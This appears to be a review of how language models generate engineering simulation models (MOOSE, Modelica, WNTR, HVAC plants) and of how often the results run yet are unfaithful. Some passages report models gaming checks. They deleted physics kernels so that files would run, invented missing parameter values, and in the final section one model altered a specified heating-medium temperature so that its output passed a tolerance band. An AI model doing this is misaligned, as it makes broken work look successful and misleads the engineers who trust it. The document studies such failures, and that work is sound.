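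### How many files run, and how many of those are faithful

In a separate test, Song and colleagues ran the files in MOOSE and compared feedback on crashes with feedback on the equations. Both versions used the same additional software, which fills in missing standard blocks, connects material properties and corrects names. The figures are percentages of all 220 tasks:

| Language model | Feedback | Ran | Ran, IFS at least 0.85 | Ran, IFS below 0.85 |
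|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Crashes | 83.2 | 43.2 | 40.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Equations | 91.4 | 60.0 | 31.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | Crashes | 82.3 | 42.3 | 40.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | Equations | 86.8 | 56.8 | 30.0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | Crashes | 74.1 | 35.0 | 39.1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | Equations | 87.7 | 60.0 | 27.7 |

When the language models received feedback only on crashes, about half of the files that ran were unfaithful. With feedback on the equations, the share was about a third, which is still high because unfaithful files run without any warning.

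The criterion for "ran" is very weak. A file passes if MOOSE exits without an error code, if the solver starts before the first error appears, or if no error appears within two seconds. A simulation that starts and then diverges therefore counts as running. The 40 per cent probably includes some visible errors that appear a little later, so it is not a rate of silent errors. A successful exit code is also weak evidence that a simulation worked. *Verifying the Outputs of PDE Solvers* (2026) records a generated solver that returned one even though it had crashed and produced no valid numbers.

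The column of faithful files is also uncertain, because a file can score 0.85 with a missing source or several wrong values. The 60 per cent figure therefore does not measure the share of correct simulations.

### Why repairing crashes can produce more wrong models

MOOSE stops with an error if a kernel refers to a material property that the file never defines. The language model can remove the error by defining the property or by deleting the kernel. Song and colleagues found that the model typically deleted the kernel when given a general request to review the file and fix any problems. In one elasticity task, it deleted the kernels for mechanical stress because the elastic properties were missing. The repaired file contained no physics, and its score fell from 0.61 to zero. In another task, the model restructured the whole file in response to a small mismatch in a material property. The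 file lost two of its three boundary conditions, and its score fell from 0.90 to 0.41.

They also explicitly asked DeepSeek to prefer a simplified file that runs if the full problem was difficult. On 20 tasks with coupled physics, MOOSE then accepted 16 files instead of 4, but four of the 16 scored at least 0.1 lower than before. One prompt described a two-dimensional steel part that absorbs carbon while oil cools it. The accepted file described one-dimensional heat conduction and left out both the carbon and the oil.

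Deletion is probably the smaller part of the problem. A file that crashes often has wrong equations too, and fixing only the crash leaves those equations in a file that now runs. In a test where DeepSeek could consult the official MOOSE documentation, crash repair and the additional software raised the share of files that ran from 41.8 to 74.1 per cent. Faithful files accounted for 10 points of that increase and unfaithful ones for 22. The mean score hardly changed, from 0.672 to 0.660, which suggests that most of these unfaithful files already had the wrong equations before the repair.

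In *CodePDE*, Li, Marwah and colleagues (2025) had 16 language models write Python solvers for five families of differential equations, including compressible gas flow and flow through a porous medium. On average, 41 per cent of the programs were bug-free at the first attempt, and 84 per cent were after up to four rounds of self-debugging, in which the language model received the error messages. These rates count any program that runs as bug-free. The prompt also states the equations, so the language model doesn't have to work out which terms the physics requires, a step that MooseBench requires.

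Li and colleagues measured accuracy separately, as the error divided by the size of the true solution, so a program that returns zero everywhere has an error of 1. GPT-4o mini, a small, older model, wrote 32 programs for each family. Its best programs had errors of 1.00 for flow through a porous medium and 0.99 for Burgers' equation, a simple model of how shock waves form. Yet GPT-4o mini had one of the lowest failure rates in the convergence test, 8.6 per cent. This test checks whether the results settle as the grid is refined, and they can settle on a wrong answer. *Verifying the Outputs of PDE Solvers* demonstrates this with five versions of a solver, each with a different plausible bug. All five converged, but a separate check of the computed field caught every bug.

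Stronger models did much better in *CodePDE*. When Li and colleagues told the language models how large their errors were and let them revise, the best programs beat the hand-written reference solvers on four of the five families of equations. This feedback requires a known solution, which an engineer with a new device doesn't have. On the fifth family, the reaction-diffusion equation, most models had errors of around 20 per cent before revision, against 0.2 per cent for the reference solver. The generated programs approximated the reaction numerically, while the reference solver used an exact formula. The equation in the code was right, but fitting its reaction rate to measurements could still give a wrong value, because the fit would also compensate for the numerical error.

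Newer models also write programs that run but give inaccurate results. *PDEAgent-Bench* (2026) counts these separately from crashes. With the finite-element library Firedrake, 40.2 per cent of Gemini 3.1 Pro's programs ran but exceeded the permitted error. For most models in the benchmark, however, crashes were more common than inaccurate results.

### When the language model misreads the task

Song and colleagues calculate all the published scores with the expert's contract. In practical use there is no expert file, so the refinement loop compares the generated file with the contract that the language model extracted from the prompt. This comparison can catch only errors introduced after the contract was extracted.

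One prompt in the paper specifies convective cooling on the right side of a body, where the heat loss depends on how much warmer the surface is than its surroundings. The generated file fixed the surface at the temperature of the surroundings, which made temperatures near that side wrong by about 80 K. If the contract lists convective cooling, the loop reports that the boundary condition is wrong. But if the language model wrote "fixed temperature" into the contract, the file matches the contract and the loop reports no error. The finite-element model then has no heat-transfer coefficient, so an engineer can't correct the cooling by fitting one.

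It is hard to tell how often this happens. Good contracts generally led to good files. The mean score was 0.772 when GPT-5.4 wrote the contracts and DeepSeek wrote the files, compared with 0.765 for DeepSeek alone, so using a stronger model to write the contracts made little difference for DeepSeek. An engineer could also check the contract before the language model writes any code. The contract is a short list of terms and boundary conditions, which is much easier to check than an input file.

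The score can also miss wrong numerical values. Song and colleagues made 30 pairs of simulations, each with a correct file and an altered one, and all of them converged. When the alteration was a wrong coefficient, the score could stay close to 1 even though the computed field had clearly changed. This is because the coefficient is set in a separate material block and may pass through several definitions before it reaches the equation. A second score compares the material values directly where both files state them. Of the 176 files that allowed this comparison, 32 had good structure but bad values. DeepSeek received the list of wrong values for 22 of these files and improved all 22.

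Chiang and He use "silent drift" to describe an unverified number or geometric assumption that carries through from an early stage to later ones because nothing requires anyone to revisit it. Calibration can sometimes prompt someone to do so. One file in the MOOSE study had a thermal conductivity of 0.3 instead of 3 W/(m·K), and a fit to a recorded warming curve could correct this if the heat capacity is known. Comparing contracts mostly finds errors that a fit can't repair, and it misses many that a fit can repair. An engineer with measurements therefore has good reason to compare the equations before calibrating.

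### Tests that an expert writes in advance

In *Chain of Unit-Physics*, Sharma and Raman (2025) have an expert write physical tests before any code exists. The generated program must pass these tests, so that checking it does not rely on the language model's own reading of the task. For a reacting gas, the tests check, without a reference solution, that the mass fractions of all substances add up to one, that pressure, density and temperature satisfy the ideal gas law, that temperatures stay within a plausible range, and that the amount of an inert gas does not change.

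In their system, one agent plans, another writes candidate programs in parallel, a third fixes crashes, and a fourth runs the expert's tests and reports failures to the planner. The task was to calculate how long a hydrogen mixture at 1300 K and atmospheric pressure takes to ignite. The program could get gas properties from Cantera, an established chemistry library, but had to do the time integration itself. Four of five runs succeeded, typically after five or six iterations, and the other ran out of iterations. Across a range of starting temperatures, the generated program's results differed from those of an expert's program by an average of 0.003 per cent. During development, one of the tests failed because the program used an unsuitable set of chemical reactions, and the agents corrected the problem.

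Five commercial systems from 2025, including ChatGPT and Claude Code, failed the same task without the tests. This comparison covers only one task. Sharma and Raman also didn't run their own agents without the tests, so it is unclear how much of their success comes from the tests and how much from the repeated attempts.

The listed tests would miss some of the errors that the study describes. One program by Llama 3.3 ran to the end but gave the wrong ignition delay because it defined ignition as the moment when the gas had warmed by 100 K. It could still pass the tests that the mass fractions add up to one and that the gas obeys the ideal gas law, because these check the state of the gas and not the definition of ignition. Claude Sonnet 4.5 used the constant-pressure energy equation for a vessel of constant volume. With small enough time steps, that program could pass these tests too, although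 an energy balance would expose the error. The stated tolerance for the sum of the mass fractions, $10^{-16}$, is also too strict. Double-precision numbers cannot resolve differences that small near 1, so rounding alone could make a correct program fail.

Having the language model write the tests would save the expert's time but bring back the original weakness. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026) examines agents that could run and revise their own finite-element code and identifies six ways their self-checks failed on work they submitted as finished. Sharma and Raman accept that the burden moves to the expert. If a wrong program passes, they attribute this to a gap in the expert's tests.

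## Pipe networks and chemical reactors: the effect of the modelling language and the kinds of mistake

The programs in MecEng were in Python, which has millions of public code repositories. Many engineering models are written in specialised languages such as Modelica, for which much less code exists. In *Simulation Code Generation for Fluid Systems using Large Language Models*, Stürmer, Knack and colleagues (2026) had ten language models write code in both kinds of language. Their results show how much the success rate can depend on the language.

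### One description, two simulators

Each task starts from a structured list of the pipes, pumps, tanks and valves in a fluid system, with their connections, parameter values and units. The language model writes a general function for each type of component, and a program can then apply these functions to any such list to produce a simulation. For each function, the language model has to choose the right element from the simulator's library, fill in its arguments and convert the units. Because all pipes share one function, a mistake in it affects every pipe in every network.

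One target is WNTR, a Python library that *Markov Decision Process Approximation Methods for Water Distribution Network Inspection and Maintenance* (2026) describes as the most common open-source tool for simulating water networks. The other is the Modelica Standard Library. With Modelica, the functions return text that forms a Modelica file, and a compiler still has to accept that file.

The three WNTR networks come with the library and have 9 to 92 junctions and water demand that varies over time. The four Modelica systems are small industrial plants with more complex behaviour, such as control of the liquid level in a tank. Every prompt contains the task, the data format and an example network. Stürmer and colleagues tested this prompt alone and with four kinds of extra material: documentation, function signatures without the function bodies, a short hand-picked selection of library code,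 and the full library code. For WNTR, the selection has about 6,000 words and the full code about 85,000.

They then measured three things. The pass rate is the share of functions that run on a dummy input. The call score compares the library calls in the generated code with those in an expert's version and penalises both missing and superfluous calls, and a similar score covers the arguments. Simulation fidelity compares the simulated pressures, flows and water levels $\hat{y}(t)$ with the reference values $y(t)$. A component counts as correct if

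$$\frac{\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left|y(t)-\hat{y}(t)\right|}{\max_t y(t)-\min_t y(t)} \le 0.05$$

Fidelity is the share of components that meet this limit. Water pressures in a network depend on one another, so one wrong conversion can make many components miss the limit.

### Success in Python, failure in Modelica

Qwen3-Coder-Next, an 80-billion-parameter model specialised in code, wrote WNTR functions of which up to 89 per cent ran, but only 7 to 25 per cent of its Modelica functions did. With the best prompts, all the WNTR functions by two much larger models, Kimi K2.5 and GLM-5.1, ran, as did 87 per cent of Kimi K2.5's Modelica functions and 72 per cent of GLM-5.1's. Prompts with hand-picked code gave the best results overall, while those with the full library code did no better than those with only the signatures.

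The published rates correspond to only 13 functions for Modelica and six for WNTR, so a single function changes a Modelica score by 8 points and a WNTR score by 17. The paper also lists a Modelica pass rate of 46 per cent for Qwen3-Coder-Next with the full library code, well outside the range of 7 to 25 per cent. The model may therefore fail less often in Modelica than the lower figures suggest.

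Good pass rates did not lead to good simulations in either language. None of the single prompts produced a Modelica model that ran directly. In WNTR, with the full library code, Kimi K2.5 reached an average fidelity of 12.5 per cent and Qwen3-Coder-Next reached zero, although most of its library calls were correct.

A generated valve function in the paper shows how this can happen. If the description doesn't state the type of valve, the function defaults to a pressure-reducing valve, and it converts "open" to a setting of 1.0. For this type of valve, the setting in WNTR is the pressure to maintain downstream, so a valve described as open would throttle the flow until that pressure fell to 1 metre of water. If the valve leads to a junction that does not exist yet, the function creates one at elevation zero instead of stopping with an error.

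### Does exposure to the language explain the gap?

Stürmer and colleagues conclude that exposure to the target language in training matters more than the number of parameters. Giagnorio, Martin-Lopez and Bavota (2026) provide good evidence that exposure matters in *No Resource, No Benchmarks, No Problem?*. They gave four older language models the same programming tasks in nine languages. The average success rate was 79 per cent in Python and Java, 62 per cent in five less common languages, and 9 per cent in Gleam and MoonBit, which are so new that the models had seen hardly any code in them. The models did better in Lua than in R, although R has nearly twice as many repositories, so popularity was not the only factor. Giagnorio and colleagues suggest that Lua's similarity to Python may help.

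Language models have had some Modelica in their training data, but complete Modelica models are scarce. In *ModBench* (2026), Sadrnezhaad, Sjölund and colleagues analysed the history of the Modelica Standard Library. Recent versions contain over 6,000 classes, of which only about 6.5 per cent are set up to run as simulations. Most of the others are parts and supporting definitions, so a language model trained on this library would have many examples of components such as resistors but few of complete circuits.

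The fluid benchmark cannot isolate the effect of exposure to Modelica because it does not measure how much Modelica was in each language model's training data. According to the Qwen Team's *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026), that model's training data included code in 370 languages, but the roughly 800,000 practice tasks with runnable tests covered only about nine. Kimi K2.5 may do better because its training data contained more Modelica, or because a larger model retains more of a rare language. Size alone is not enough, since Devstral 2, with 123 billion parameters, also did poorly in Modelica.

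The two sets of tasks also differ in other ways. The Modelica plants include control logic, and the Modelica library has several classes for what the description just calls a "valve" or a "pump". The description also leaves out some settings that only one of the simulators needs, such as starting conditions. Some of the Modelica failures may therefore come from missing information.

Results within Modelica also vary widely with the language model and the prompt. In *Automating Modelica Module Generation Using Large Language Models*, Wan, Lu and colleagues (2025) asked language models to write control modules for buildings. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, produced no executable code without examples. With carefully prepared prompts, Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded on up to 100 per cent of simple logic blocks and 83 per cent of the control modules. Frochte and Schmidt report that agents have since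 built working Modelica models of motors and drive trains. Language models' limited exposure to Modelica probably makes it harder for them, but they can still write working code in it.

### Whole files and a repair agent

In a separate experiment, Stürmer and colleagues asked the language models to write the complete Modelica file for one of the plants, without the intermediate functions. None produced a file that the compiler could translate. Stürmer and colleagues had expected this task to be simpler, but a file is valid only if every part of it is. If a file had 13 parts, each with an independent 87 per cent chance of being valid, the whole file would be valid only 16 per cent of the time. The experiment covered one plant and gave the language models no chance to correct compiler errors, so it is weak evidence of what an agent could do.

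They also tested OpenCode, an open-source coding agent, with two of the language models. It could read the library's source code. In one version, it also had to keep revising until a check confirmed that the code ran. The table gives averages over three runs, in per cent, and the single prompt included the full library code:

| Language model | Method | Modelica functions that ran | Modelica fidelity | WNTR functions that ran | WNTR fidelity |
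|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | Single prompt | 87.2 | 0 | 83.3 | 12.5 |
| Kimi K2.5 | Agent | 69.2 | 0 | 88.9 | 13.1 |
| Kimi K2.5 | Agent with check | 92.3 | 0 | 94.4 | 37.5 |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | Single prompt | 46.2 | 0 | 88.9 | 0 |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | Agent | 25.6 | 0 | 88.9 | 1.5 |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | Agent with check | 84.6 | 0 | 94.4 | 6.3 |

With the check, 85 per cent of Qwen3-Coder-Next's Modelica functions ran, although the model had no further training in the language. Much of its difficulty was evidently with details that error messages can reveal. The agent corrected missing brackets, wrong imports and wrong argument names, and the resulting Modelica models could be simulated. It did not correct wrong components or wrong unit conversions, and Modelica fidelity stayed at zero. In WNTR, fidelity rose for both language models, but Kimi K2.5's average of 37.5 per cent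 had an equally large standard deviation.

Stürmer and colleagues attribute the low fidelity to a fundamental inability of language models to reason about physical laws. Their experiment doesn't support such a broad conclusion, because the check only tested whether the code ran, so an agent that had chosen the wrong valve received the same message as one that had chosen the right valve. In the *CodePDE* study, by contrast, language models were told how large their errors were and improved their solvers. The fidelity limit also hides differences between inaccurate simulations, because a tank level with an average error of 6 per cent counts as wrong just as a tank that never fills does.

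### A catalogue of mistakes in reactor models

Unlike the fluid benchmark, the earlier study *Text2Model* (Rupprecht, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) counts each kind of physical mistake, in models of chemical reactors. It tested three language models on writing Modelica equations for stirred tanks in which substances react: Llama 3.1 8B, a version of it with additional training on 790 reactor examples, and GPT-4o. Newer models have long since replaced all three, so the counts are useful mainly for showing what kinds of mistake occur.

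The main test had 26 reactors, one from each of the templates behind the training examples, with new numbers. Rupprecht and colleagues read every answer and counted the mistakes by hand:

| Mistake | Llama 3.1 8B | Fine-tuned Llama | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong unit conversion of a parameter | 112 | 41 | 50 |
| Wrong syntax in a declaration | 89 | 0 | 27 |
| Wrong parameter value | 0 | 17 | 1 |
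| Undefined variable | 4 | 29 | 0 |
| Wrong equation | 112 | 39 | 42 |
| Structural error | 6 | 14 | 2 |
| Mixed units in the equations | 14 | 0 | 63 |
| Other syntax error | 56 | 15 | 4 |

Here, "structural error" means only that the equations cannot determine all the unknowns. One model can contain many mistakes, so these numbers are not failure rates.

Fine-tuning removed most of the baseline's mistakes, but the two reactors with variable density accounted for 32 of the fine-tuned model's 39 wrong equations and 13 of its 14 structural errors. Only two of the 26 training templates covered such reactors. On four new types of task, the fine-tuned model made 14 equation errors and GPT-4o made eight. Unlike GPT-4o, the fine-tuned model did not write correct reaction rates for parallel and consecutive reactions.

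None of the three language models correctly formulated a new variable-density reactor with five substances. A reactor model can treat the mixture's volume as known when density is constant, but if density changes during the reaction, it needs an additional equation to calculate the volume from the current contents. All three got this equation wrong.

Another task deliberately left out necessary parameter values. Both Llama versions invented them, while GPT-4o invented one and left another undefined. The fine-tuned model and GPT-4o still have zero wrong values counted for this set, because that category covers only values the user supplied. The published counts therefore understate how often the language models invented numbers.

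### Which mistakes could a fit absorb?

A fit could absorb some of these mistakes, either by correcting them or by merely hiding them:

| Mistake | Could a fit absorb it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Syntax error or undefined variable | No | The model produces no output to compare with measurements |
| Structural error | No | The equations have no unique solution |
| Wrong parameter value | Yes | The fit can change this number or another with the same effect |
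| Wrong conversion factor | Yes | The error multiplies a single number |
| Mixed units in an equation | Sometimes | Some parameter must scale the affected term without disturbing others |
| Wrong library component | Only near the fitted conditions | The component keeps its own equation |
| Wrong equation or missing term | Usually not | The fit cannot rewrite the equation |

An example answer that Rupprecht and colleagues use to illustrate the categories contains several of these mistakes. The reactor holds 44,494 cubic centimetres, and about 0.02 cubic metres of liquid flow through it per second, enough to replace its contents in 2.2 seconds. The code doesn't convert the volume to cubic metres, so with the correct flow the replacement would take 26 days. A fit could find the right volume if its search range allowed a change by a factor of a million. The code also omits the outflow from the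 equation for one substance. In a tank with no reaction, this substance would accumulate forever instead of levelling off at its concentration in the feed. Changing the volume or the flow would only change how fast it accumulates.

Unit errors, which also occur in air-conditioning specifications, are easy to hide when the fit changes a different parameter. In the Hazen–Williams formula, which WNTR uses by default, the pressure loss in a pipe is proportional to

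$$\frac{Q^{1.852}}{C^{1.852}\,d^{4.871}}$$

where $Q$ is the flow, $d$ the diameter and $C$ a coefficient for the smoothness of the wall. If the diameter is 10 per cent too large, a fit can lower $C$ by 22 per cent and reproduce the pressure loss at every flow. But the pipe then holds 21 per cent too much water, so the model overestimates by 21 per cent how long water takes to pass through it. This matters to an engineer who wants to know how much chlorine is left at the tap.

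Some unit errors change the form of the equation. The rate of a reaction typically depends on $e^{-E/(RT)}$, with $T$ in kelvins. If the code uses degrees Celsius, the denominator is offset, which no constant factor can correct. Whatever the value of $E$, the relative increase in the rate per degree should fall by 30 per cent between 30 and 90 °C, but in the faulty model it falls by 89 per cent. Mixing calories and joules introduces a constant factor of 4.184, which a fit could absorb by changing the heat of reaction. In the example answer, however, that parameter also determines the speed of the reverse reaction, which correcting the heat balance this way would distort.

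Wrong components and missing equations can look right over a limited range. Flow through a linear valve is proportional to the pressure difference, whereas flow through an ordinary turbulent valve is proportional to the square root of the pressure difference. If both are fitted to pass 1 kg/s at 1 bar, the linear valve passes 4 kg/s at 4 bar and the turbulent one passes 2 kg/s.

Omitting the volume equation has a similar effect. Suppose a substance in a closed tank decays at a rate proportional to its amount, and the mixture has shrunk by 10 per cent by the time half of the substance is gone. The concentration is then 56 per cent of its initial value instead of 50 per cent, and a model with constant volume would fit a rate constant that is 15 per cent too low. In a dilute mixture, which hardly shrinks, the same model would give the correct rate constant. Fitting both experiments together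 would reveal the error.

In the main test, 60 per cent of GPT-4o's mistakes were wrong values, wrong conversions or mixed units, which fitting to measurements might compensate for. The share was 37 per cent for the fine-tuned Llama and 32 per cent for the original Llama. These shares are upper limits on what fitting could compensate for, because GPT-4o made more than four such mistakes per reactor on average, and a few concentration and temperature curves may not determine that many parameters.

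Checking units before fitting is therefore worthwhile. The fine-tuned model consistently declared quantities with Modelica's types, such as "Concentration" and "Density", which let the simulation software detect inconsistent units. GPT-4o mostly declared plain numbers, which prevents this check. Even with Modelica's types, the software would accept a number that was converted wrongly but has the correct unit.

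## Air-conditioning plants: models that converge to the wrong operating state

A language model that only lists a plant's equipment, connections and sizes cannot make the error found in the reactor models, which was to leave a term out of an equation. But one wrong size can change the temperature and humidity throughout an air-conditioning plant, because the machines exchange heat and moisture. In November 2026, Joo and colleagues tested how often language models make such mistakes. They used software from the group's earlier desiccant study to turn each list into a Simulink model.

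Most research in this field focuses on whether generated models run and how much time they save. Neubauer, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models for HVAC Operations in Building Energy Systems*, reviewed 66 studies, 32 of them on building energy models. For this group, they identify models that are "executable but wrong" as the critical risk. Only a small minority of these studies checked their results against calibration criteria or in buildings in use.

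### How one wrong size affects a whole plant

Nine of the fourteen plants in the benchmark have a running desiccant wheel, also called a rotor. The International Institute of Refrigeration's *Dehumidification in Air Conditioning* (2026) describes the wheel as a honeycomb, coated with a material such as silica gel or zeolite, that turns between two air streams. On the process side, humid air leaves its moisture in the coating. On the regeneration side, hot air drives the moisture out. Wheels can dry air to dew points as low as −70 °C, which ordinary cooling coils can't reach, and battery factories use them for their dry rooms.

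In their earlier study, Joo and colleagues described each side of the wheel by one moisture content and one temperature. In simplified notation, the moisture balance of side $i$ is

$$m_i\,\frac{dw_i}{dt} = a_i + c\,(w_j - w_i)$$

Here $m_i$ is the mass of the wheel on that side, $w_i$ its moisture content and $w_j$ the moisture content of the other side. The wheel takes water from the air at the rate $a_i$, which is negative on the regeneration side. The last term describes the moisture that the rotation carries between the two sides, and $c$ increases with the wheel's speed. A similar equation gives the temperature, with an extra term for the heat released when the coating takes up water.

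Suppose a language model chooses a regeneration heater that is too large. The regeneration air gets hotter and drives more water out of the desiccant wheel, so the wheel reaches the process side drier and hotter than it should. It then takes more water from the process air, which releases more heat. The plant delivers air that is too dry and too warm, even though the wheel is the right size.

Recirculation can increase the error. In the earlier study, 45 per cent of the air entering the wheel comes back from the test chamber. If a component warmed the air by 1 K too much and nothing else in the loop changed that error, the returning air would add another 0.45 K on the second pass and 0.20 K on the third, and the total error would settle at 1.8 K.

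### From a valid file to a steady simulation

Joo and colleagues grade each attempt by the highest of four levels it reaches. At level 1, the list must be a valid file with all the required sections. A supply temperature of 16 °C written as 16 K still parses, because the format only requires a number there. A range check catches this error, and also requires pressures between 80 and 120 kPa and relative humidities between 0 and 1.

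At level 2, the software has to build the Simulink model. The build fails if the list contains invented equipment or doesn't specify where air returns to an earlier point in the plant.

Level 3 requires the simulation to finish within a time limit and end in a physically possible, nearly steady state. Temperatures alone are not enough to check this in a plant with a desiccant wheel, because they settle long before the moisture in the wheel does. A wheel that starts dry can take up water for hours, and during that time it delivers drier air than it can in continuous operation. Adding the moisture balances of the two sides cancels the rotation terms, so the total water in the wheel stays constant only if the process side takes up as much water as the regeneration side gives off. The test requires these two amounts to agree within 5 per cent.

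The temperature limit is much looser. A simulation counts as steady if no temperature changes by more than 50 K per 1,000 seconds. Joo and colleagues chose this limit because the simulations of two simple plants cover only 100 seconds, and the room temperatures are still settling at the end. In the reference models of the other twelve plants, temperatures change by less than 0.05 K per 1,000 seconds. Some of the failures that count as converged may therefore have ended while their temperatures were still changing.

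### Tolerance bands from changes in size

Level 4 compares the generated model's temperature, dew point and mass flow at one or two points in the plant with those of a reference model that the language model is never given. A fixed tolerance would be hard to justify because the descriptions give operating values but leave out most component sizes, so two engineers could reasonably choose slightly different coils and get slightly different temperatures.

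Joo and colleagues therefore changed the sizes given in each reference model, one at a time, by plus and minus 20 per cent, which they regard as a typical step between neighbouring standard sizes. They simulated every variant. The tolerance band runs from the lowest to the highest value among the variants that converge. It must also extend to either side of the reference value by at least 0.5 °C for temperature and dew point, and by at least 1 per cent for mass flow.

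The second rule matters for a coil that reheats the supply air in one of the test-chamber plants. The software lets a heating coil warm the air by at most 95 per cent of the temperature difference between the incoming air and the heating medium. The reference coil works at this limit, so a larger coil makes no difference, while a smaller one delivers cooler air. The variants range from about 1 °C below the reference to less than 0.1 °C above it. Without the rule's minimum, a model 0.1 °C too warm would fail and one 1 °C too cold would pass. The minimum moves the upper end of the band to 0.5 °C above the reference.

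The bands differ greatly in width. In a simple recirculating plant, the reference supply temperature is 19.44 °C and the band runs from 18.93 to 19.94 °C, barely wider than the minimum. For the test chamber with its wheel running, the reference dew point of the supply air is −14.8 °C and the band runs from −19.9 to −6.6 °C. Air at the dry end contains about a third less water vapour than the reference, and air at the humid end almost twice as much. This width reflects how sensitive the plant is to its sizes, but a model that passes can still predict the room's dryness poorly.

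The pass rate depends moderately on the width of the simulated ranges. When Joo and colleagues halved the width, the overall pass rate fell from 66.4 to 58.0 per cent. When they widened the ranges by half, it rose to 68.6 per cent.

None of these comparisons uses measurements, and the study fits no parameters. Frochte and Schmidt, by contrast, judge generated models against measured data and their noise. Joo and colleagues rely on their earlier validation of the component physics on the real test chamber, which five of the fourteen plants represent. In that validation, the calibrated wheel model missed the manufacturer's rated frost point by about 8 °C at the rated operating point, which is outside the chamber's usual range. A generated model that matches its reference exactly can therefore still be wrong about the real plant.

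### Building, converging and matching the reference

Eight language models attempted each of the fourteen plants five times, for a total of 560 trials. The prompt contained the component library, the file format, a guide to typical sizes and a description of the plant in everyday engineering language. After a failed attempt, the language model received the error message and could revise its list up to three times. A trial ended as soon as an attempt reached level 4.

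Seven of the eight language models produced a list that built in 98.6 to 100 per cent of their trials, and a simulation that converged in at least 80.0 per cent. The same seven reached level 4 in only 50.0 to 98.6 per cent. The exception was Qwen3.5-9B, a small model that ran on a local workstation and produced a list that built in only 21.4 per cent of its trials. The table gives the share of trials, in per cent, that reached level 4, and the share in which the last attempt reached a lower level than an earlier one:

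| Language model | Passed at first attempt | Passed after up to three repairs | Ended worse than its best attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67.1 | 98.6 | 0.0 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 37.1 | 92.9 | 1.4 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 64.3 | 80.0 | 14.3 |
| GLM-5.3 | 25.7 | 71.4 | 20.0 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 35.7 | 70.0 | 4.3 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 30.0 | 61.4 | 10.0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 44.3 | 50.0 | 18.6 |
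| Qwen3.5-9B | 1.4 | 7.1 | 28.6 |

The pass rate depended little on who wrote the plant descriptions. Claude Sonnet 5, which was not among the eight models, wrote the main set. Practising engineers and another language model, GPT-5.6 Terra, wrote separate sets for six of the plants. On those six, the pass rate was 83.8 per cent with Claude's descriptions, 80.0 per cent with the engineers' and 79.2 per cent with GPT-5.6 Terra's.

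### How much the repairs helped

Repairs raised the overall pass rate from 38.2 to 66.4 per cent, and most of the gain came from the first repair. Claude Opus 5.5's pass rate, for example, rose from 67.1 to 97.1 per cent after one repair and by only 1.4 points after that.

Some of this gain depends on information that an engineer with a new plant wouldn't have. When a model fails at level 4, the error message gives the band that the temperature, dew point or flow should have reached, which comes from the hidden reference model. For a real plant, the band would have to come from measurements. The final pass rates are therefore probably higher than the same repair loop would achieve without a reference.

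GPT-6.1 Sol is a partial exception. All of its first attempts that converged also passed, so its first repairs responded only to errors in the file, the build or the convergence. These repairs still doubled its pass rate, from 37.1 to 74.3 per cent. In the fluid benchmark by Stürmer and colleagues, a loop that checked only whether the code ran improved the syntax but had little effect on accuracy. Such feedback probably helps more here because the library already contains the physics, so a list that builds and converges can be wrong in fewer ways.

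Repairs can also make things worse. According to the rates in the table, the last attempt reached a lower level than an earlier one in 68 trials. Because a trial stops once it passes, all 68 are among the 188 trials that never passed, and they make up 36 per cent of that group. An output limit of 16,384 tokens probably contributed, because an attempt that reached it usually broke off before the list was complete and got level 0, even if the previous attempt had converged.

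### Why models converged to the wrong state

Of the 188 failed trials, 93 produced a model that built and converged but did not match the reference. Another 50 failed because of errors in the text or format, and 48 of those were by Qwen3.5-9B. In 27 more, the language model declared a recirculation loop incorrectly. A unit error was the main fault of the best attempt in only one trial.

Attempts that converged but failed were often far from the reference. In one plant with a desiccant wheel, they were up to 13 °C off, while the attempts that passed were within 0.3 °C. In the test chamber at its driest operating point, one attempt's supply air was 18.8 °C too warm, and another's exhaust air was 38.1 °C too cold. Both attempts included every type of component in the reference, so checking the equipment list would not have revealed the errors.

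The language models passed 84.5 per cent of the trials on plants without a running wheel, but only 56.4 per cent on plants with one. Part of this gap comes from a sentence in the sizing guide that recommends a large regeneration heater when a small air flow has to be heated nearly to the 80 °C of the heating medium. Four plants appear to fit this case, but only one of their reference models uses the large heater. In the other three, following the guide can overheat the regeneration air and push the model out of its band.

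Joo and colleagues traced 39 of the 93 converged failures to this heater. They acknowledge that the prompt allows either size, and counting these trials as passes raises the overall pass rate to 73.4 per cent. The three plants also account for almost all the failures of the best language models on plants with a wheel. On the other six such plants, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol passed every trial and Gemini 3.8 Flash passed 96.7 per cent. Three of the weaker models still did much worse on these six than on plants without a running wheel. DeepSeek V4 Pro, for example, passed 40 per cent of its trials on the six and 92 per cent on the plants without a running wheel.

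Most of DeepSeek's failures, however, involved missing components rather than wrong sizes. If a model must also contain every type of component in the reference, the share of DeepSeek's trials that count as converged falls from 88.6 to 54.3 per cent, a drop of 24 trials. Across all eight language models the drop is 31 trials, so about a third of the converged failures had a structural error.

The repair procedure helps to explain this, because the message after a failed attempt contained the previous list and the error but not the description of the plant. If the output limit had cut off the first answer, the language model had little information about the plant. On the test chamber, one DeepSeek repair left out the wheel and the regeneration heater. It also took in outdoor air at 30 °C and 70 per cent relative humidity, values from an example in the file template. All eleven converged attempts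 that replaced the test chamber with another system used air at the same temperature and humidity.

Fitting to measurements cannot add a wheel that is missing from the model, but it could correct a wrong heater size if the size still affects the output. Once a heater has reached the 95 per cent limit, making it larger does not change the output, so its size cannot be inferred from the data.

### Passing by changing the operating conditions

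The level 4 message gives the permitted range, so a language model can bring its result into that range by changing an operating value stated in the description instead of correcting the wrong size. Joo and colleagues checked for this by comparing the values in every passing list with those in its description.

In one trial on the test chamber, Claude Haiku 5.5 chose a regeneration heater with twice the effective area of the reference heater. After its second repair the simulation converged, but the regeneration exhaust air was at 92.4 °C instead of about 81.5 °C. The third repair kept the oversized heater and lowered the temperature of its heating medium from the specified 142 °C to 117 °C. The exhaust temperature fell to 73.2 °C, which is within the accepted band, and the attempt passed.

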